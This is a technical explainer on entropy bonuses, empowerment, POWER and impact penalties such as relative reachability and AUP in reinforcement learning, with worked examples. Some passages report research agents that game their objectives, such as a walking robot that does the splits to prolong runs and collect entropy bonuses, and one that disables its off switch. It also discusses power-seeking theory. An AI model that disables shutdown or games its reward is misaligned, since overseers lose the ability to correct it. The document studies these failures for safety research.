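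If the environment is deterministic and the sensors show the full state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after $n$ steps. For five steps on the grid, that is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits. In the wind, it is zero. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by the same three researchers, adds a box that the agent can push. Near the box, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position adds to the possible outcomes. If the agent can't sense the box, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere.

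Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a state is for achieving many different goals. They call this POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the highest discounted total that any policy could earn from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the reward for its current state. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

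Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move to a second state and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back, POWER is only about 0.58 for $\gamma$ close to 1, even though the agent can still reach both states.

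POWER also depends on which goals are averaged over. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state.

Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Their theorem is about agents that take the best actions for some reward, so it doesn't show that random action keeps options open. Its wider meaning is also disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it whatever the consequences, because they may have other goals that count against it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to the idea that power is generally useful, but proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

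### The information in a sequence of actions

None of these three measures is action entropy, but the earlier one-step formula for redundant actions extends to whole sequences and connects action entropy to empowerment. For any fixed starting state,

$$I(A^n; S_n) = H(A^n) - H(A^n \mid S_n)$$

Empowerment maximizes the left side, which is the information the actions carry about the outcome. The last term is again the part of the action entropy that the outcome does not reveal. In a deterministic environment, $H(A^n)$ is the action entropy summed over the $n$ steps.

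Suppose the possible action sequences lead to $M$ different outcomes. If all sequences are equally likely and no two lead to the same outcome, action entropy equals $\log M$, the number of options on a log scale. Unequal probabilities lower action entropy, and duplicate outcomes let it exceed $\log M$, so otherwise the two are equal only if these effects happen to cancel.

Klyubin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent has a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result. The agent has no control, but if it chooses among them uniformly at random, its action entropy is 6.64 bits per step.

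### A closet and a hall

Soft actor-critic takes future entropy into account, but this does not solve the problem of duplicate outcomes. Substituting its policy formula into the soft value gives

$$V(s) = \alpha\ln\sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

Without reward or discounting, and with deterministic dynamics, $Q(s,a)$ is simply the soft value of the next state, $s_a$, with one step fewer to go. Let $V_n(s)$ be the soft value with $n$ steps left, and write $N_n(s) = \exp(V_n(s)/\alpha)$. The equation becomes

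$$N_n(s) = \sum_a N_{n-1}(s_a), \qquad N_0(s) = 1$$

This is the rule for counting action sequences, because the number that start in a state is the sum of the numbers that remain after each possible first action. The soft value is therefore $\alpha\ln N_n(s)$, the temperature times the logarithm of the number of available action sequences.

Suppose an agent faces two one-way doors. One leads to a closet, a single state with four actions that do nothing. The other leads to the middle of a 25-by-40 hall of 1,000 cells, where the four actions move the agent up, down, left or right. (A move into a wall leaves it in place.) Over ten steps, both places allow $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ action sequences, or 20 bits. Their soft values are equal, so the agent enters the closet half the time and can never leave. The values stay equal under discounting because both places add the same entropy at every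 step.

In the hall, the million sequences end in only 121 different cells. If the agent acts uniformly at random, the entropy of its final position is about 5.4 bits, so the identity splits the 20 bits into 5.4 bits that can be recovered from the final position and 14.6 bits that can't. If the agent instead chooses sequences that make all 121 cells equally likely, the information rises to 6.9 bits, which is its empowerment. In the closet, none of the 20 bits can be recovered from the final position.

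The table adds a hall, where the wind determines every move, and a closet with only one action. The POWER column uses the random rewards described above, with $\gamma$ close to 1.

| Place | Highest action entropy over ten steps | Possible states after ten steps | Ten-step empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 20 bits | 121 | 6.9 bits | over 0.99 |
| Windy hall | 20 bits | 121 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
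| Closet with four actions | 20 bits | 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Closet with one action | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |

POWER is high in the hall because the agent can walk to the best of the 126 cells along the walls and stay there by pushing against the wall. The best of 126 random rewards averages 126/127.

Random action can also close off options. If the hall has a door to the four-action closet, an agent that acts uniformly at random will eventually go through it, and the objective doesn't reward avoiding it.

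### When the agent does avoid the closet

The claim holds when losing options also means losing action sequences. If the agent has only one action available in the closet, it can follow only one ten-step sequence there, and it enters about once in a million attempts. The result is the same if entering the closet ends the run, because the agent has no actions left to choose.

The agent's preference depends on how many actions are available, regardless of what they do. With three useless actions, the closet has 59,049 possible action sequences, and the agent enters it about 5% of the time. Raising the number of useless actions to five gives 9.8 million sequences, and the agent then chooses the closet over the hall 90% of the time.

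A designer can check the claim by seeing whether the list of available actions changes when the agent loses options. In many simulators the list never changes. For example, a robot lying on its back can send the same motor commands as one standing up. If the list is fixed and there is no reward, an action-entropy bonus can discourage a loss of options only if that loss ends the run.

### Rewards for staying alive and for stopping early

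If the agent collects a positive bonus at every step until the run ends, the bonus also rewards survival. With four equally likely actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, acting randomly forever earns a total discounted bonus of about $139\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about 13.9, so the agent would turn down a one-time reward of 13 for ending the run.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this effect "reward inflation" and demonstrate it on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the run stops. Each action is a number between −1 and 1. Actions of 0.8 or more move the agent right, and all others move it left. A uniform choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the bonus is about 0.14 per step. This exceeds the 0.05 loss, so the agent does better by never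 finishing.

The way the actions are coded makes this worse. An agent that always moves left can choose uniformly from 90% of the range, for an entropy of 0.59 nats. An agent that always moves right has only 10% of the range, so its entropy is at most −1.61 nats. An agent that heads straight for the end therefore loses at least another 0.32 per step.

In the experiment, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress with a fixed temperature. When the temperature was tuned automatically, it eventually learned to finish every time, but it needed more training than two modified versions, SACLite and SACZero. SACLite uses entropy only in the policy update, as A3C does. SACZero keeps future entropy but subtracts a running average, so the mean bonus is about zero.

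An agent can also survive without moving usefully. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps with soft actor-critic, the robot began doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. This prolonged the run, so the robot collected more entropy bonuses. It was still doing the splits at two million steps, although automatic tuning had made the bonus very small by then.

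With continuous actions, the effect can reverse. If the range of possible actions has length 0.5, even a uniform choice has an entropy of −0.69 nats, so the entropy term lowers the agent's return by at least $0.69\alpha$ at every step. Yu and colleagues point out that the agent then tends to end the run early, even when staying alive might be best.

The sign of the entropy bonus can depend on the units used for actions. Rescaling an action from the range −1 to 1 to the range −0.25 to 0.25 changes the maximum entropy from 0.69 to −0.69 nats, even if the robot's possible movements stay the same. Soft actor-critic's default target of −1 nat per action dimension also makes the bonus negative, so an agent at that target loses $\alpha$ of reward per dimension for every step it stays alive.

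If runs never end, adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best. Yu and colleagues tested this with a version of the chain that continues after the agent reaches the last position. All three methods learned to spend 47 of 50 steps there, the maximum possible.

They recommend SACLite, which performed about as well as soft actor-critic or better across a large set of control tasks. However, SACLite leaves future entropy out of its value estimates, which removes the effect the claim relies on. The agent then has no entropy-based reason to avoid a closet, even one where only one action is available.

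### Causal entropic forces

One of the boldest versions of the claim comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose a force that pushes a system towards states from which it has a greater diversity of future paths:

$$F(x_0) = T_c\,\nabla S_c(x_0), \qquad S_c(x_0) = -k_B\int \Pr(x \mid x_0)\,\ln\Pr(x \mid x_0)\,\mathcal{D}x$$

The integral is over all paths $x$ of a fixed duration that start at $x_0$, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, this force pushed a particle to the middle of its box. It made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. It also made one disc use another to free a third from a tube, and two discs work together to pull an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that adaptive behaviour in general could come from agents that maximize the diversity of their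 accessible future paths.

This entropy is over paths of physical states, so two actions with the same effect don't count as two options. The randomness comes from thermal noise rather than from a policy, and the force vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic. The simulations are therefore not direct evidence of how an agent with an entropy bonus would behave.

Kappen (2013) replied in *Comment* that, with the noise they used, the force should be zero in discrete time. Path entropy, like trajectory entropy, is a sum over steps. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, path entropy is the same from every starting point, so it has no gradient to produce a force. The closet and the hall tie for a similar reason.

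Kappen allows for exceptions. Absorbing walls remove paths and can make the entropy depend on the starting point, but Wissner-Gross and Freer specify elastic collisions, which Kappen argues leave the entropy unchanged. Kappen thinks hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation examples, but not the particle or pole examples. In continuous time, path entropy is infinite. A comparison with a reference motion can replace it, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference motion.

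Including a hidden variable in the state can change path entropy, as in the case of a random walker on a short line. If a walker that steps into the wall bounces to the neighbouring position, both moves from the last position lead to the same place. Path entropy is therefore lower near the wall, and maximizing it favours the middle. If the state also records whether the walker hit the wall, the two moves lead to different states. Path entropy is then 1 bit per step everywhere, so maximizing it no longer favours the middle.

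### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much of the space of future actions and states as possible. Their agent has no external reward and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\alpha\,H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

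The first term is action entropy, and the second is environment noise. Despite the word "occupancy", the objective does not contain the visitation distribution. With $\beta = 0$, it is the soft actor-critic objective without reward.

The main test uses a grid of four rooms, each with a food source. The agent uses one unit of energy per step and dies when it runs out. With $\beta = 0$, the agent entered all four rooms and visited every location unless the food sources were poor. When its energy was low, it went to the food with little or no randomness. An agent rewarded for food stayed mostly near one source, and an agent that acted uniformly at random died before it had explored much of the grid.

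This is good evidence that maximizing action entropy can keep an agent's options open, but the result depends on which actions the designer lists for each state. A living agent has nine actions in open space, fewer next to a wall, and only one after death. If the designer gave every state nine actions, including useless ones for blocked moves and for a dead agent, uniform choice would be optimal everywhere, and the agent would starve like the random one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that in open space with few constraints, their principle amounts to a random walk.

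They also show that a small change to the formula removes the effect. If the objective penalizes divergence from a uniform policy, the bonus in a state with $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ actions is $H(A \mid s) - \ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|$. Its maximum is zero in every state, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding death and acts as a random walker. An entropy bonus and a divergence penalty are therefore interchangeable only if every state has the same number of actions and ending the run doesn't change which policy scores higher.

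Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also offer a proof that path entropy is the only reasonable measure of occupancy. They require that less likely paths count for more, that the measure changes smoothly with probability, and that the occupancy of a path is the sum over its parts. But a path in this proof includes actions as well as states, so the closet's four useless actions start four different paths.

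With $\beta > 0$, noise itself becomes attractive. In one test, every action in one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring location. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time there, while those with a longer planning horizon spent less, because they could not reliably get food in that room. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative $\beta$ would approximate empowerment by favouring predictable results. A negative $\beta$ would penalize the windy hall, but the four-action closet would keep its full score because it is perfectly predictable.

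Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their agent with agents that always move towards the state with the most empowerment. These agents went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and in a balancing task they kept the pole close to upright. The researchers count this lack of variety against empowerment. But empowerment measures what an agent could do, while action entropy rewards only the variety of the choices it makes. Whether the lack of variety is a flaw therefore depends on whether the designer wants the agent to have options or to use them.

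*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything. Mylonas finds that these agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs. Agents based on active inference, a theory in which prior preferences guide behaviour, mostly stay near one food source.

Keeping options open can also conflict with learning about the environment. Viteri and colleagues construct a five-state example in which one action at the start reveals an unknown fact about the environment. With equal weights on the two terms, every policy that is optimal under the maximum occupancy principle takes this action only a third of the time. In another example, an agent can either inspect an alarm to learn whether it will ever ring or keep a display that responds to its buttons. An agent that maximizes empowerment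 keeps the display and skips the inspection.

### Preserving another agent's choices

An agent that maximizes only its own action entropy has little reason to protect anyone else's options. In another experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent could open and close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on one side. With $\beta = 1$, the pet's random movements counted towards the agent's objective as environment noise, and the agent left the fence open almost all the time.

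Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, make another agent's options the explicit goal. A helper assists a leader without knowing what the leader wants, by maximizing one of three measures of the leader's choice:

| Measure | What it counts | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | States the leader's policy could reach after $n$ steps | Small grids |
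| Entropic choice | Entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps | Small grids |
| Immediate choice | Action entropy of the leader's policy | A foraging game and a game of tag |

Immediate choice is a shortcut for one-step entropic choice that assumes no two actions lead to the same state. Franzmeyer and colleagues used it in the larger games because long-term state distributions took too much computation to estimate.

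In the grids, the first two measures led to the same behaviour, so the horizon mattered more than the choice between them. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper learned to hold a door open so that the leader could reach an apple. In a second grid, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had few choices inside. Immediate choice measures options only one step ahead, so only the helper's discount factor protects against this kind of mistake.

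In the foraging game, two agents have to cooperate to collect apples. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum and its reward was 94% of the maximum. With a random partner, the figures were 19% and 4%. Helpers trained to increase the leader's immediate choice did about as well as helpers trained on its reward. In the game of tag, where helpers shielded the leader from pursuers, those trained to increase immediate choice did better.

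These results show that action entropy can be a useful sign of another agent's options, but they depend on the leader. The leader had already learned its task, and Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it takes better actions with higher probability. Such a leader acts randomly when it has several good actions, for example when two apples are equally close, but also when all its actions are equally useless. In the four-action closet, it would choose evenly, so its action entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum. A helper that maximizes immediate choice would then gain nothing by letting it out, but one that maximizes discrete choice over ten steps would open the door, because that adds states the leader can reach.

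## Judging a claim that wide coverage keeps options open

Wide coverage shows that an agent has visited many states, but the agent's options depend on the reachable set, which is the states it could still get to. How well coverage predicts options depends on whether the agent can undo its moves.

### When every move can be undone

If an agent can get back from everywhere it goes and has no limit on its number of steps, the set of states it can reach never changes. Suppose all the doors in the night guard's building open both ways. A guard who tours the eight rooms can always reach all eight, and so can a guard who never leaves the office. Touring the rooms therefore neither removes options nor adds any.

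In such an environment, coverage is evidence of reachability because the agent can return to every state it has visited. State-visitation entropy also gives a minimum number of reachable states. For example, an agent with an entropy of 3 bits must have visited at least eight states. It may be able to reach many more than it visits, as the guard in the office can.

If it isn't known whether moves can be undone, return visits can help show it. An agent that visits A, then B, then A again in one run shows that each state can be reached from the other. A single pass through a series of states shows only that each state leads to the later ones, but a second pass in the same run shows that every state in the series can be reached from every other. Visits pooled over several runs can't show this, because each run begins with a reset.

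Whether a move is reversible also depends on the time allowed. On a one-way ring of 1,000 positions, an agent needs 999 steps to undo one step. Within 100 steps, it can always reach 101 positions, counting its own, so that number never falls, but it can't return to the position just behind it.

Some planners fail to account for irreversible moves because their measure of distance is the same in both directions. If going through a door takes one step, the measure implies that coming back does too, even if the door has locked. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) shows that when planners choose actions in short blocks and use a symmetric measure, an irreversible outcome adds at most one block to the estimated time to the goal.

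### A one-way door

Suppose a one-way door leads from a room of four states to a hall of eight. The agent starts in the room. In either place, it can cycle through all the states, spending equal time in each, or wait in any state. It can reach all 12 states from the room but only eight from the hall.

In a single run that never ends, an agent that tours the room forever has a state entropy of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If it ever goes through the door, the share of the run it spent in the room shrinks toward zero, and touring the hall gives 3 bits. An agent that maximizes state entropy therefore leaves the room, which reduces its reachable set from 12 states to eight. An agent that maximized the size of its reachable set would stay in the room.

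With a time limit, the agent still leaves, but at a different time. In a run of 1,200 steps, its best plan is to tour the room for 400 steps and the hall for 800. Each of the 12 states then gets 100 visits, for an entropy of $\log_2 12$, or 3.58 bits.

The best policy is different if the entropy is taken over many endless runs together. Suppose the agent stays in the room in a fraction $p$ of its runs and tours the hall in the rest. The pooled entropy in bits is

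$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + 2p + 3(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 1/3$, where all 12 states get equal shares and the entropy again reaches 3.58 bits. The agent has to make this choice once and remember it. If it instead left the room with some fixed probability on every round, it would eventually end up in the hall in every run.

| Policy | Pooled entropy | Single-run entropy | States still reachable |
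|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 12 |
| Always go to the hall | 3 bits | 3 bits | 8 |
| Stay in a third of runs | 3.58 bits | 2.67 bits | 12 in a third of runs, 8 in the rest |

An agent maximizing the pooled objective goes through the door in some runs even if there is almost nothing behind it. Suppose the door led to a single dead end instead of the hall. An agent maximizing the entropy of one endless run would stay in the room, because its entropy in the dead end would be zero. With pooled runs, the best policy would enter the dead end in a fifth of runs, which raises the entropy from 2 bits to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits.

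A paper's formula may not show which behaviour to expect. Mutti and colleagues point out that the usual theory averages over infinitely many runs, while practical methods compute entropy from a finite batch of experience. An assessor should therefore check how many runs each entropy estimate uses.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about agents that learn from reward and are sure to approach the best possible performance in any environment they might be in. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Under mild assumptions, it eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become impossible to bring about. For example, it eventually either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself.

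### The highest possible score with no options left

A high pooled score can be a poor measure of an agent's options, as a three-state example from Viteri and colleagues shows. The agent starts in one state with two actions, each of which leads to one of two states it can never leave. One action, RANDOM, sends it to either state with equal probability. The other, TEST, always leads to the same state, but the agent doesn't know in advance which one. Taking TEST would reveal the only unknown fact about the environment.

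If the agent takes TEST with probability $p$, the entropy of its discounted visitation distribution is

$$h(\gamma) + \gamma\,h\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $x$ and $1-x$. The maximum is at $p = 0$, so the best policy always takes RANDOM. Its first action is fully predictable, and the environment makes the fair random choice between the two final states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this policy scores 1.07 bits. Of these, 0.99 come from the split between the final states and 0.08 from the time spent at the start. Always taking TEST scores only 0.08 bits.

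Viteri and colleagues use the example to show that maximizing state entropy can deprive an agent of information. After RANDOM, nothing the agent sees depends on the unknown fact, so it can't predict the result of TEST better than by guessing. This holds for every discount factor below 1, however long the agent collects data.

They draw no conclusion about options, but the example suggests that wide coverage doesn't always keep them open. The agent reaches the highest possible state-visitation entropy, yet after one step it can reach only the state it is in. This doesn't show that the objective caused the loss of options, because TEST would have trapped the agent too.

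The example does show this if the agent can also wait at the start for as long as it likes. Waiting forever keeps all three states reachable but has zero state entropy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy that maximizes state entropy takes RANDOM with a probability of about 2% at each step and otherwise waits. Each state then gets a third of the discounted weight, which gives the maximum entropy of 1.58 bits, but the agent eventually traps itself in every run.

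### Noise without control

RANDOM also shows that a varied set of visited states can come from the environment rather than the agent. For a fixed starting state, the entropy of the state after $n$ steps splits in the same way as transition entropy:

$$H(S_n) = I(A^n; S_n) + H(S_n \mid A^n)$$

State entropy gives equal weight to two parts. The first is the information that the agent's actions carry about the state, which empowerment maximizes. The second is noise from the environment.

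Suppose an agent picks one of eight rooms at every step, but with some probability a wind carries it to a random room instead. The table compares an agent that always picks the same room with one that picks at random.

| Chance that the wind decides | State entropy, same aim every time | State entropy, random aim | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 50% | 2.22 bits | 3 bits | 0.78 bits |
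| 100% | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

As control disappears, state entropy rises from zero to its maximum for the agent with a fixed aim, but stays at its maximum for the agent with a random aim. Coverage alone therefore can't show whether an agent has full control or none.

The display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm example falls between these extremes. It shows a digit that the agent chooses with its buttons and a colour that a fair coin determines. If the agent presses the buttons at random, each reading has 2 bits of entropy, but the agent controls only one of those bits.

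An agent can also have wide coverage without control or noise. A passenger who can't get off a circular bus line visits every stop equally often but can't choose where to go next.

In a simulator, an assessor can measure the two parts separately by returning the agent to the same state and replaying one action sequence many times. Any variation in the final states comes from noise. If changing the actions adds no further variation, the agent has no control over where it ends up.

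### Relative reachability

Some researchers have built measures of options into an agent's objective, usually to prevent side effects, meaning damage that an agent does because its reward function omits it. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for the options it destroys.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

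$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, $R$ is the highest probability of ever getting there. With $\gamma_r < 1$, states that take longer to reach count for less. The penalty compares the agent's state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing:

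$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all $S$ states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, going through the one-way door makes four of the 12 states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/3. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight, which determines how much reward the hall must contain before the agent will leave the room.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can still move it, although the agent can't restore the original arrangement exactly. The simpler penalty is the same for both paths, so the agent took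 the shortest one. With relative reachability, it took the longer path and performed close to the best possible.

Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalizing a loss of empowerment. In a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, an agent might destroy a dish of sushi and replace it with a vase. Its empowerment could stay the same because it gained as many possible outcomes as it lost. Relative reachability counts the lost outcomes regardless of what the agent gains.

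### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, protect the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest discounted total the agent could earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then maximizes

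$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

AUP penalizes the same one-way door much less than relative reachability does. Suppose each auxiliary reward gives every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is close to 1. From the room, the agent could settle in the best of 12 states, worth 12/13 on average. From the hall, it could settle in the best of eight, worth 8/9. (These are also the POWER values of the two places.) The difference is 1/27 of the original value, so with many auxiliary rewards the penalty before weighting is about 1/27, compared with 1/3 for relative reachability. The AUP penalty is smaller because a random goal usually has a good substitute in the hall, whereas relative reachability counts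 every lost state. If the room contains something irreplaceable, the AUP designer needs to include auxiliary rewards that depend on it.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each designed to test for a different mistake. AUP avoided all five mistakes with as few as five random auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability failed in two grids. In one, the agent disabled its off switch. In the other, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

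Both failures came from choices that a designer can change. The version of relative reachability in this test penalized only losses, so it didn't penalize disabling the off switch, which leaves the agent with more options than being shut down. AUP penalizes gains as well, although this can discourage useful improvements. The vase failure came from comparing the agent's state with a world in which it had never acted and the vase had broken, so putting the vase back removed the difference. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two changes, so the results don't show that attainable utility is the better measure.

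In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger games in which an agent can damage patterns of living cells. They used a single auxiliary reward from a network that compressed each observation to one number. In the game with randomly appearing cells, side effects with AUP were 39% of those without the penalty, and the agent earned 11% more reward. In another game, AUP reduced side effects by only about a quarter.

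### Objections to both measures

An agent that protects its options may interfere with changes that would have happened anyway. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for being able to complete possible future tasks. In their two-state example, the default action moves the agent from the first state to the second. For most sets of future tasks, the agent does better by staying in the first state, because it can still reach both states from there. Similarly, an agent might take food away from a person about to eat it, because some future task could need the food. They fix this by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible by default. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

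The choice of default can also cause problems. If the agent compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, it can fail to stop damage it has set in motion. In another example from the same paper, an agent opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. At the next step, the default already includes the vase breaking, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

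Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise several other objections:

- Doing nothing can be dangerous. If the agent is driving a car on a highway, the default is a crash.
- In a chaotic environment, every action changes the future a great deal, so a strong penalty can stop the agent from acting at all.
- The size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. A chemical plant that minimizes its total waste may choose a process whose waste is mostly toxic. AUP can reflect such differences through its auxiliary rewards, but the designer then has to specify what matters.
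- The range of useful penalty weights can be very narrow. A designer who gradually lowers the weight may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that acts unsafely.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adds that AUP gives no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm and requires knowing the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward. The paper's method keeps the form of AUP's penalty but accepts any scoring function and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is in use.

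The most basic limitation is that both measures protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection to AUP and the future-task method. Someone else may lose options without any change in what the agent can do. For example, if an agent can pass through a locked gate, locking it doesn't reduce the agent's options but may trap a person behind it.

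### Questions to ask about a claim

1. **Entropy of what?** Entropy over actions or visited states describes what the agent does. A claim about options also needs a measure of what the agent can still reach, control or achieve.
2. **Averaged over what?** Ask how many runs went into the entropy figure, how long they were, and how many states the agent could still reach at the end of each one.
3. **Which moves are irreversible?** Ask which moves the agent can't undo within the time that matters, and how often it makes them.
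4. **Who controls the outcome?** Ask how much of the variety remains when the agent repeats the same actions, and whether the claim concerns the agent's options or those of the people around it.
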